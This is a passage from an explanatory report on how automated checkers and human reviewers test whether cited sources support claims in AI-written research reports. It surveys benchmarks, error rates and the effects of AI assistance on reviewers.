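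The checker then pairs each claim with the sources to test it against. Onweller and colleagues do this with fixed rules and no language model. Their program recognises numbered references, footnotes and links, and expands a range such as 1–3 into three citations. The same report therefore always produces the same pairs of sentences and sources. But the program can't detect that citation B covers only the first half of the Ellwick sentence, so it pairs the whole sentence with each page.

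A checker that tests only sentences with citations also skips much of a typical report, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. To deal with this, *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, sorts claims into six types. The examples here are about Ellwick Bridge.

| Type | Where the evidence is | Example | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | In June 2021 the county closed the bridge to lorries (A). | Yes |
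| B | A citation earlier in the same section or paragraph | Cars may still cross. | Yes |
| C | A citation in an earlier section or paragraph | The lorry ban followed the discovery of cracks. | Yes |
| D | None needed, because the sentence sums up the report itself | This section has described the closure. | No |
| E | None needed, because it is common knowledge or the author's own result | Lorries are heavier than cars. | No |
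| F | Needed, but the report gives no source | The repairs cost £4 million. | No |

For types B and C, a language model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on, and the checker adds their citations to any in the claim's own sentence. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking. If *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in sentence *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the checker tests *s* against *C*(*s*) together with *C*(*k*) for every sentence *k* in *R*(*s*).

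In the reports they examined, only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation. They estimate that back-tracking raises the share a checker can test to about 91%. This is probably optimistic, because they measured back-tracking only on 131 claims that the model had already assigned to the right type. About 71% of the citations it recovered for those claims were correct, and it found about 74% of the citations it should have.

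Han and colleagues describe the method as robust to such mistakes, because a claim passes only if the borrowed source supports it. But the method can still reject a supported claim. For example, if the model borrows the history page for the claim about the lorry ban, the claim will fail even though the notice supports it.

A type F claim, such as an invented repair cost with no citation, doesn't lower DEER's factuality score, because that score is the number of supported claims of types A to C divided by all claims of those types. Removing the citations from a report's weakest claims could even raise the score. DEER partly compensates by separately scoring the share of all claims that belong to types A to C, which would fall if citations were removed.

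### Fetching the pages

A program then downloads the cited pages. This can fail because some pages load their text only after running code in a browser, some block automated visitors, and some are behind a paywall. Onweller and colleagues' system retries failed requests up to five times. DEER has a separate "error" label for pages the checker can't read.

Two people checked 100 claims for DEER by hand. They found 82 supported and 5 unsupported, and the remaining 13 were presumably the ones they couldn't check. Counting those 13 as failures gives a support rate of 82%, and leaving them out gives 94%. DEER's factuality formula divides by all claims of types A to C, so it appears to count unreadable pages as failures even though they have a separate label.

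A page can also change after the writer has read it. If the county repairs the bridge and replaces its notice with one allowing lorries again, a checker that reads the page a year later may reject a sentence that was correct when written. Saving a copy of each page when the writer reads it would solve this.

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI analysts that answer questions about cryptocurrency, compares each claim with the recorded results of the agent's own searches and data requests. These records show what the agent received, even if a price has changed since. But readers of a finished report usually can't make this comparison because they don't have access to the records.

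### Choosing passages

Long pages take more computation to check and can make the model less accurate, so many checkers pass on only part of the page. DEER divides each page into passages of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), ranks them by similarity to the claim and keeps the top two. This causes a false alarm if the supporting sentence is in a dropped passage, and may cause a miss if a dropped passage contains an exception or a correction.

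False alarms were more common in DEER's own test. With two passages per claim, the checker agreed with the human labels on 67 of 87 claims. The humans rejected only five claims, so at least 15 of the checker's 20 errors were false alarms. Giving it four passages per claim removed two errors, which suggests that most of the others were not caused by having too few passages.

### Entailment models

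The simplest tool for deciding whether a source supports a claim is an entailment model, trained on pairs of texts to recognise when the first implies the second. The best version of MiniCheck, one such model, has 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It takes a document and a claim and returns a score, normally between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as support.

To train the checker, its developers needed examples in which a small change to a document removes its support for a claim. For each fact in a claim, they had GPT-4 write two sentences that established the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences, and wrote it again with one of them left out. The second document looks much like the first but usually no longer supports the claim. Examples like these teach the model to check every part of a claim and to combine information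 from different sentences.

When a claim has several possible sources, MiniCheck scores the claim against each one separately and keeps the highest score. The claim passes if that score is above 0.5. This works if a single document contains everything the claim needs, which the developers assume. The whole Ellwick sentence would fail, because the notice lacks the opening year and the history page lacks everything else. Joining the two pages into one document would fix this, as the developers note.

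Taking the highest score also makes the checker more likely to miss an unsupported claim as the number of passages grows, because one wrong acceptance is enough for the claim to pass. If a model wrongly accepted an unsupported claim on 2% of passages, and these errors were independent, an unsupported claim tested against 30 passages would pass about 45% of the time. The real figure would be lower because errors on similar passages tend to coincide.

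The rule also passes a claim when one passage supports it and another contradicts it. MiniCheck couldn't report the conflict anyway, because it has only two labels and gives the same one to claims the source contradicts and claims the source doesn't address. It also gives no reasons, so a reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can't see which part of the sentence caused it.

### Judge models

A judge model receives the claim, the passages and written instructions. It can read several sources together, do arithmetic, use any set of labels and explain its answer. Changing the standard for support requires a new prompt but no retraining.

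Because of this flexibility, a judge's verdict depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. DEER's rules require the source to contain the core facts of a claim "clearly and directly", and they list causes among those facts. A judge that follows them should reject the Ellwick sentence because the notice gives no reason for the closure. Onweller and colleagues' judge accepts facts that are merely consistent with the source, so it would probably accept the word "because". The two judges would then disagree even though both had read the notice correctly.

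A judge model's training can also affect its verdict. If its training data included the fact that a famous bridge opened in 1931, the model may accept that date even when the cited page doesn't give it. The checker would then miss an unsupported claim, and the error would be hard to spot because the claim is true.

### Agents that search for more evidence

Both kinds of model can work only with the passages they receive, while a search agent looks for its own. SAFE sends a series of queries to Google for each small claim and judges the claim from the short extracts in the search results. At each step, FIRE, a later system, gives a verdict if its confidence is high enough and otherwise writes another query. Huang and colleagues argue that short extracts are not enough for deep research reports, where the evidence for a claim may be spread across a whole paper.

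Their agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents. Applied to the Ellwick sentence, it would work like this:

1. It reads the full report to learn that "it" means Ellwick Bridge.
2. It writes up to five broad search queries, perhaps one about the bridge's history and another about the lorry ban.
3. It searches Google, and a language model summarises each document it finds.
4. It writes detailed questions for each document, such as "Does this council report give a reason for the closure?" The answers recover details that the summaries left out.
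5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it goes back to the second step, up to a limit of two rounds and 40 sources.

The agent then labels the sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and writes an explanation that cites the documents. In this case it might find council minutes that give the reason for the closure, which would settle whether "because" is correct.

If the search misses an important document, the agent may reject a true claim or accept a false one.

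A search agent also differs from the other two kinds of checker because it tests whether the available literature supports the claim, whatever source the report cites. Huang and colleagues chose this approach because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and many claims have no citation. But if the minutes confirm the reason for the closure, the agent will accept the sentence even though the cited notice doesn't give one.

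A checker can also reject a claim that its cited source supports. Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with paper abstracts. One claim was that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supports this, but the agent rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up had found some increase in cardiovascular disease. The rejection is useful to a doctor, but it is a false alarm when checking whether the source supports the claim.

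Even human experts can mix up the two questions. One report stated that some research proposes training special models to grade long texts, and it cited a paper that describes earlier work that way. DeepFact-Eval accepted the sentence. An expert looked up the earlier work, found that it had trained no such model, and marked the sentence as contradictory. Huang and colleagues list this as an error by DeepFact-Eval, but under the definition of support used here, DeepFact-Eval was right about the citation.

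### Combining the verdicts

If the checker has split a sentence into claims, it may need to combine their verdicts into one. Huang and colleagues use a strict rule in which a single contradicted claim makes the whole sentence contradictory. If no claim is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive, the sentence is inconclusive. It counts as supported only if every claim is supported.

Under this rule, a sentence with more claims is more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will reject about 19% of fully supported sentences with four claims. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but then a sentence with three trivial true claims and one serious error gets 75%.

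The table shows how the Ellwick sentence would score under six designs if every other step went perfectly. A "strict" checker requires the source to state the cause, and a "lenient" one accepts the order of events as enough.

| What the checker tests | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence against each page, counting each pair | 0 of 2 |
| The whole sentence against each page, keeping the highest score | 0 of 1 |
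| The whole sentence against both pages together, strict | 0 of 1 |
| The whole sentence against both pages together, lenient | 1 of 1 |
| Three small claims, without "because" | 3 of 3 |
| Four small claims, one of them about the cause, strict | 3 of 4 |

### Claims drawn from several sources

Joining the pages solves the problem only when they agree. Eswaran and colleagues describe an answer that gave a cryptocurrency's highest-ever price as $0.195, while another of the agent's tools had returned $0.1812. A checker that looks only at the source of the first figure will find full support. It would have to read everything the agent read to detect the conflict. In their test, between 6% and 10% of answers, depending on the model, failed to deal with a conflict of this kind.

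### Tables and calculations

A source may support a number without containing it. Eswaran and colleagues therefore use three labels. A claim is "exact" if the agent's search results or data directly support it, "derived" if it follows from them by simple reasoning or by adding up figures, and "fabricated" if nothing the agent retrieved supports it. Between 23% and 33% of the claims were derived, depending on the model. A checker that requires each number to appear in the source would wrongly reject many of these derived claims.

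A checker that accepts derived numbers has to do the calculation itself. Huang and colleagues planted errors in real reports to test their reviewers, and one error changed a figure for antibiotic resistance genes in soil. The original sentence gave a rate of about one gene per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered version gave one per 300 and expressed the range as a percentage, which made the two harder to compare. A checker that matches only the topic and general form of the sentence would accept either version.

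Converting a web page to plain text can also separate a number in a table from its row and column headings. The checker may then reject a correct figure or accept one that belongs to a different row.

### Claims that something does not exist

Suppose the report adds, "No other bridge in the county has a lorry ban." If the county's website states this, the claim is easy to check. If the report cites only a list of current bans, the checker has to know that the list is complete. If there is no such source, the checker finds nothing, as it would if the claim were true. Most checkers treat finding nothing as a lack of support, so they will reject many true claims of this kind.

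A search agent can do a little better, because one counterexample refutes the claim and a thorough search that finds none is some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on where the agent looked. A search of 40 web pages may miss the notice for a small bridge at the other end of the county.

Deep research reports often contain such claims, sometimes implicitly. One report in Huang and colleagues' collection called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty, which implies that no other approach is more promising. The expert found reviews that praised the method but none that ranked it first, and marked the sentence inconclusive.

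Another report stated that data on patients' preferences for the HIV drug lenacapavir were "absent in the sources". This claim is about all the report's sources, so a checker could test it only by going through every one. The expert marked the passage as contradictory because of an error about a different drug, and the explanation doesn't mention lenacapavir.

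## How many errors do human reviewers miss, and does AI help them?

Most readers don't open cited pages to compare them with the claims. When researchers paid specialists to check reports in their own fields, the specialists missed roughly a quarter to a half of the errors. AI assistance can reduce that share, but it can also lead reviewers to abandon correct judgments.

### Do readers open the sources?

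Browsing records give the clearest evidence of how often people open the sources cited in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who shared their browsing for March 2025. On search pages with an AI summary, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

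The summaries may not have caused the whole drop from 15% to 8%. Google shows them more often for questions and long queries, and people who type those may have had less need to click anyway. Pew Research Center recorded at most three sources per summary and looked only at the next page each person visited, so it probably missed some clicks. But even if the true figure is much higher than 1%, people would still rarely check the sources.

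People report clicking on links more often than Pew Research Center's figures suggest. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Of those who had seen an AI answer to a search, 33% said they always or often clicked its links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) reports a poll of 1,000 US adults for a marketing agency, in which 13.3% said they clicked on a website link every time they saw an AI summary. If that were true, and they searched about as often as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks on about 13% of visits to search pages with an AI summary. Pew found clicks on about 9% of visits, counting both the summary's sources and the ordinary results.

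In the *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In a British study described in Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. Among chatbot users who click, 44% do so to verify facts, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. All these 2026 figures are self-reported, and the gap between the 2025 surveys and the browsing records suggests that they are too high.

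In *Seeing to Think*, He and Liu (2026) recorded 372 people writing short essays with an AI research assistant, whose answers showed each person about 26 citations. On average, participants opened sources between 1.2 and 4.5 times, depending on how the screen displayed them, and spent between 23 and 69 seconds reading them in total. Their essays cited about 5.4 sources, so in every version of the display, the average participant cited more sources than they opened. The task required at least four citations, which probably encouraged this, and participants often looked at short previews without opening the source.

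None of this evidence is about deep research reports. Someone relying on a long report has more at stake than someone looking up a shop's opening hours and may check more carefully, but they also have far more citations to check.

### What specialists miss

To measure how well reviewers check claims, researchers take claims whose correct label they already know and hide them among ordinary ones, so that reviewers treat them all alike. Huang and colleagues did this while building the set of labelled claims on which they tested DeepFact-Eval.

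The reviewers were doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, three deep research systems answered them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test included 15 reports, which at three per student implies only five students. They judged about 40 sentences per report, with a preference for those that were central to the report or that an automated checker had flagged.

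The 621 sentences included 143 claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues made 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. The students knew that the task contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them for full pay.

They judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, or 87 of 143. This figure doesn't show directly how many errors they missed, because it combines the two kinds of claim. But it does set limits:

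- If they accepted all 23 supported claims, their other 64 correct answers were planted errors. They caught 64 of 120, or 53%.
- If they wrongly rejected all 23 supported claims, all 87 correct answers were planted errors. They caught 87 of 120, or 73%.

The students therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors. The true figure is probably nearer 47%, because the supported claims were easy and a specialist should have accepted most of them.

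These limits assume that the scoring was binary. The students could label a bad claim "contradictory" or "inconclusive", but the answer key had only "supported" and "unsupported". Huang and colleagues merge the two bad labels into "unsupported" when they score automated checkers. They don't say whether they did the same for the students, but the two-label key leaves no other obvious way to score them. If the scoring was stricter, some apparent misses would be errors that a student noticed but put in the wrong category.

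A reviewer who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84% on this test, because 120 of the 143 claims were wrong. The same reviewer would have scored only 27% on the rest of the sentences, because only 27% of them were unsupported. The 60.8% therefore can't be compared with accuracy on a test with a different mix of claims, but it does show that the students accepted far too many of the planted errors.

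### Why the errors got through

The planted errors were small changes to plausible sentences. One original sentence cited a 2025 paper for a finding about how resistance genes spread in soil and a 2012 paper for how long they persist. The altered version swapped the two papers. Another original sentence listed "grit", motivation and age among the factors associated with better listening scores in language learners. In the altered version, grit was the primary factor and the other two had little influence.

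A reader who opened the cited studies could catch either change. But in the published examples where the original sentence has a link, the altered sentence has none. If the students saw the sentences without links, they had to find the source themselves. They also had to judge each claim against the wider literature, which is harder than checking whether one cited page supports it. The result therefore understates how well people do at ordinary citation checking.

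The students mostly had trouble finding the errors, but they could recognise them once someone pointed them out. About a month after the main work, Huang and colleagues showed the students how each known-answer claim had been made, and the students agreed with the intended label for 99.3% of the claims. They had reported high confidence in their original judgments, so they had little sense of how many errors they had missed.

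In a pilot, the research team saw two likely reasons for the low score. Annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but got worse as the session went on. They also struggled outside their exact specialty. For example, a researcher who trained language models by trial and error was slower and less accurate on a report about document retrieval, even though both topics belong to the same broad field. Adding a second reviewer helped less than expected because the second person often deferred to the first. The team observed these effects but did not measure them.

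### Experts as judges of an AI's reasons

Huang and colleagues then had the student experts review disagreements with an AI agent, in a procedure called Audit-then-Score. The agent checks the same claims and gives a verdict on each, with reasons and evidence. Where the verdict differs from the current label, an expert compares the reasons for both and changes the label only if the agent has the better case. The agent is scored after these corrections. The experts didn't know how good each agent was, and were warned in their instructions that both they and the agent could be wrong.

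They repeated this with three agents in turn, keeping the corrected labels each time.

| Round | Agent whose verdicts the experts judged | Accuracy of the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, a general research agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

After the last round, 13 of the 143 labels were wrong. Even if all 13 were planted errors, the share missed had fallen to 11%.

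Huang and colleagues also traced who changed whose mind. The totals in their breakdown match the first round of auditing.

| What happened | Expert alone | Agent | Expert after audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both were right | Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| The agent corrected the expert | Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| The expert resisted a wrong agent | Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
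| Both were wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| The expert turned down a good correction | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| The agent misled the expert | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The agent alone was right on 72.7% of the claims. Together, the expert and the agent were right on 80.4%, which was better than either alone. The expert accepted the agent's correction four times out of five when the agent was right and the expert was wrong, and kept the right answer in 19 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong.

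The fourth row is the most worrying case, because when the expert and the agent both accept a planted error, they have no disagreement to audit. In the first round, this left 16 claims wrong, more than half of the remaining errors. Another agent can expose such an error later, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

The score rose to 90.9% after the labels had been through the expert's own review and three different agents, so it doesn't show how an expert with one good agent would score at the first attempt. The experts also saw the same claims several times, and the experiment had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without help, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Extra time probably doesn't explain most of it, because every correction in the first-round table followed a correct verdict from the agent.

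### Sending the hard cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested far more reviewers on shorter texts. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. Ordinary online workers then rated the sentences with the help of web searches, as did an AI checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They judged whether each sentence was true, regardless of any source it cited, but this takes much the same reading as a citation check.

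| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One online worker | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several workers | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with workers voting where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI checker's score. Voting helped here because the workers judged each sentence separately and couldn't defer to one another.

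Jain and colleagues ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence to decide which ones to send to human workers. They took its most common verdict as the answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' vote replaced the AI's verdict. The AI was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences and the workers on 71.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts.

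That improvement is small and was measured on only 1,918 sentences, but it shows that people who are less accurate than an AI overall can still improve on its results. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and the sentences it finds hard are not as hard for people. The gain might shrink on new material, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

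### Why showing the AI's verdict backfired

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it had found difficult. They divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include its search results, the quotes it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

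The table shows how often individual workers were right on the 280 hard sentences. The figure marked as an estimate is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.

| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% (estimate) | 69.8% |

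Workers who saw everything in the last row did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, where reviewers make mistakes with AI that they wouldn't have made alone. Because the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, the losses cancelled most of the gains. Workers who saw only the search results and quotes did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

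One explanation is that a ready-made verdict lets people skip the work. Jain and colleagues lean towards this, arguing that raw evidence makes people reach their own conclusion. But some of their other results fit it poorly. Every form of help made workers slower, and a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate ratings didn't reduce over-reliance. The verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, and the harm appeared when it came with reasoning or a confidence score. Perhaps workers read the output and found it convincing, despite several warnings that it might be wrong.

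Jain and colleagues also showed workers two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Workers didn't over-rely on these arguments, but their overall score was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided workers. This was a weak test of whether debate helps, because the display contained twice as much text as any other and they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

The evidence that quotes and search results help reviewers is only moderate. Of the nine forms of help, this was the only one that produced a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy. If none of the nine had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong. The pattern in the table is better evidence that quotes and search results help than the significance test is.

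### Why the benefit faded

The 91.3% in the earlier table comes from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. Those workers had more practice than the unaided workers who produced the 89.3% figure, so the comparison overstates how much the evidence helped.

Jain and colleagues later tested practised workers without help and with three of the earlier forms of help. Seeing the AI's evidence no longer gave them a clear advantage. Individual workers without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the earlier test. When the hard sentences went to a vote of workers, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the AI's evidence.

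The likely reason is that practised workers could find the evidence for themselves. On the hard sentences, they scored 74.1% without help, slightly more than the earlier workers had scored with the AI's search results and quotes. There was little left for the same help to add. The full display, with verdicts and confidence, now made them significantly worse and lowered their score to 70.0%. (Some of the improvement may come from weaker workers dropping out between rounds. The effect on the usefulness of the AI would be the same.)

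The AI checker in this study is old. A current one would get more of the sentences right, so there would probably be fewer cases where ordinary workers do better than the checker. But even a newer checker would help good workers little if it found only what they would have found anyway.

### Reviewing court files

A study of real errors in court files gives a more favourable picture of AI help. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can grant the other side a default judgment after checking its documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgments. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

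In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects of the most serious kind, and the court granted all six. Its attorneys have about four minutes for each case, and the files average 55 pages, so these errors reflect the working conditions more than the attorneys themselves.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant based on GPT-4.1. It extracts quotes and tables from the file, confirms that they appear there, and then writes a recommendation with links to the highlighted pages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half worked with the assistant. The students judged seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents prove the date of the last payment.

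With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%. (The abstract's "6.0% more accurate" is the relative increase.) But accuracy again combines two kinds of error, both of which can be reconstructed from the published rates for the five requirements that had any real defects.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
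|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 (25%) | 14 (16%) |
| False alarms | About 128 | About 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The assistant also helped students find eight more defects, but six of those concerned a single requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint, so the evidence that it reduces misses in general is weak. When time ran out, the website marked unfinished items as satisfied, which may have added some misses among the unaided students, who were slower.

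The assistant alone was right on about 93% of the requirements. Students using it were only about one percentage point better, a difference that Worledge and colleagues didn't find statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

### When a verdict is worth showing

The assistant in the court study showed verdicts and explanations, which had done harm at Google DeepMind. The most important difference is probably how often the AI was right on the cases people saw. The figures from Jain and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Compared with showing only search results and quotes, adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 points when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, the addition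 pays off when

7*p* > 19(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above roughly 0.73.

The AI was right on about 60% of the hard sentences at Google DeepMind and 93% of the requirements in the court study. The calculation assumes that people respond to verdicts the same way in both settings, and they may not. Court files also make checking easier, since all the evidence is in one place and each recommendation links to the exact page. A worker who doubts a verdict on a sentence from Gemini may have to start a new search.

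When people review only the difficult cases, showing them the AI's opinion may do harm even if it helps across the whole document, because the AI is least reliable on those cases.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

Nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss in an ordinary report. Planted errors solve this problem and are particularly useful for comparisons. Huang and colleagues' rise from 60.8% to 90.9% was on the same 143 claims, so a difference in difficulty can't explain it.

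These results are a poorer guide to how many errors a reviewer would miss in ordinary work. About 41% of the sentences in that study were unsupported, counting both planted and natural errors, while the analysts who checked DealsFlow's reports found full support for at least 84% of the claims. A reviewer who checks twenty good citations in a row may stop expecting a bad one. The students also knew about the hidden tests and had money at stake on them. Both differences suggest that ordinary reviewers would miss more.

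Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on its type. Changing a correct sentence usually makes it false, and a specialist may notice that without opening the source. Many real citation failures are true statements attached to the wrong page, like the price of Ansys in the investment report described earlier. Specialist knowledge doesn't help a reviewer catch these, and might make them less likely to check the source.

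Other real errors are easier to catch than the planted ones. One report in the DeepFact collection claimed that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injectable HIV drug to daily pills. It cited a company press release that doesn't mention the trial or the figure, so anyone who read the release could have seen the problem. An error in a second report was as subtle as any the researchers planted. The report linked positive emotions to greater engagement among language students and negative emotions to less, but the study it described had measured emotions as a single category.

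Tests with natural errors have a different weakness, because someone has to find the errors before reviewers can be scored on them. In the court study, three law students reviewed each file and the majority decided what counted as a defect. If at least two of them overlooked a defect, the answer key marked the document as valid. The unaided students' 25% miss rate counts only defects that other people found, so the true rate could be higher.

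## How accurate are automated checkers?

On the main public benchmark, the best automated checkers are right about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for GPT-4, when supported and unsupported claims are given equal weight. Some of the errors come from wrong labels in the benchmark, so current checkers are probably more accurate than their scores. Two checkers with the same score can also make opposite mistakes, with one accepting too many unsupported claims and the other rejecting too many supported ones.

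### Slow progress since 2024

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven sets of human-labelled claims into one test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Checkers were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The F1 score for a label combines how many of the claims with that label the checker finds and how often it is right when it uses the label. GPT-3.5, after extra training on about 13,000 claims from four of the sets, scored 78% on new claims from those sets and 82% on the other three sets. GPT-4 without that training scored 73% and 79%.

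They then analysed 321 errors made by GPT-3.5 without the extra training. In 66% of them, the model had overlooked or misread a detail. For example, one source described a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted this as support for the claim that he became a traitor. In another 26.8%, the annotators had seen a whole web page while the model saw only an extract.

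That second share may be a little high, because at least one of the published examples was labelled correctly. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, and the extract supports it by putting Ireland's last appearance 24 years before 2026. GPT-3.5 got the subtraction wrong and read the date as 1994, and Li and colleagues think the extract cannot support the claim.

Most later work uses LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The first five scores in the table come from *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a small checker trained to reason before it answers. The last two come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) and date from November.

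| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion parameters | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% |

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines the answers of three commercial models. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, one of them, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% alone, and the combined system scored 80.0%. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's full result is about two points wide, so the leading systems are effectively tied.

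The claims in LLM-AggreFact may also be easier to check than those in a deep research report. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that a checker can judge most of them by finding a passage and matching it to the claim. Few require arithmetic or evidence from several sentences.

### Predicting a human rating

Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5 and tested how closely automated scores followed those ratings. For individual statements, the correlation was 0.41 for an older metric based on an entailment model, 0.45 for a metric that uses GPT-4o to judge support, and 0.61 for another GPT-4o metric. Their own method reached 0.73. It also uses GPT-4o, but gives it the question, the whole answer and every retrieved source, including uncited ones.

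A stronger model therefore helped less than better instructions and more context. But the comparison favours the new method, because the human raters followed the principles it was built on, such as preferring a more credible source. A correlation of 0.73 also accounts for only about half of the variation in the ratings.

### Equal scores, opposite errors

The benchmark in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* is a long report on 25 topics with many planted errors. One error is a sentence describing the Taylor series as a finite sum and citing a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Only 115 of the 624 citations support their claims. The eight models that judged the citations had similar F1 scores, and their confidence intervals all overlap.

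The judges' errors were much less similar. Readers can use the published F1 scores and kappas (kappa measures agreement beyond chance) to estimate how many errors of each kind a judge made.

| Judge model | F1 | Good citations rejected, out of 115 | Bad citations accepted, out of 509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 37 (33%) | 14 (3%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 (19%) | 70 (14%) |
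| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 52 (45%) | 10 (2%) |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted seven times as many bad citations as Gemini, and Gemini rejected more than twice as many good ones. An editor who wants to catch every error would choose Gemini. In an ordinary report, where most citations are good, a researcher measuring how often citations fail would get a much higher figure with Gemini.

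In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same answers from AI systems that summarise scientific literature. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

Much of this comes from how strict each checker is. On SciFact's scientific claims, three of the five checkers were about equally good at scoring supported claims above unsupported ones. But the strictest of the five accepted only 25% of the supported claims, while the most lenient accepted 90%. Prompts can also change how strict a checker is. When Li and colleagues tried stricter prompts in *AttributionBench*, they mostly got fewer misses but more false alarms.

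Goo and colleagues also report that when one of the three checkers flagged a citation, another flagged it less than a third of the time. They conclude that no single list of flags can be trusted. However, much of this disagreement could come from the checkers using different thresholds. If one checker flags 3% of citations, and another flags those plus others for a total of 18%, their agreement on this measure is only 0.29, about what the study found.

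### Checking deep research reports

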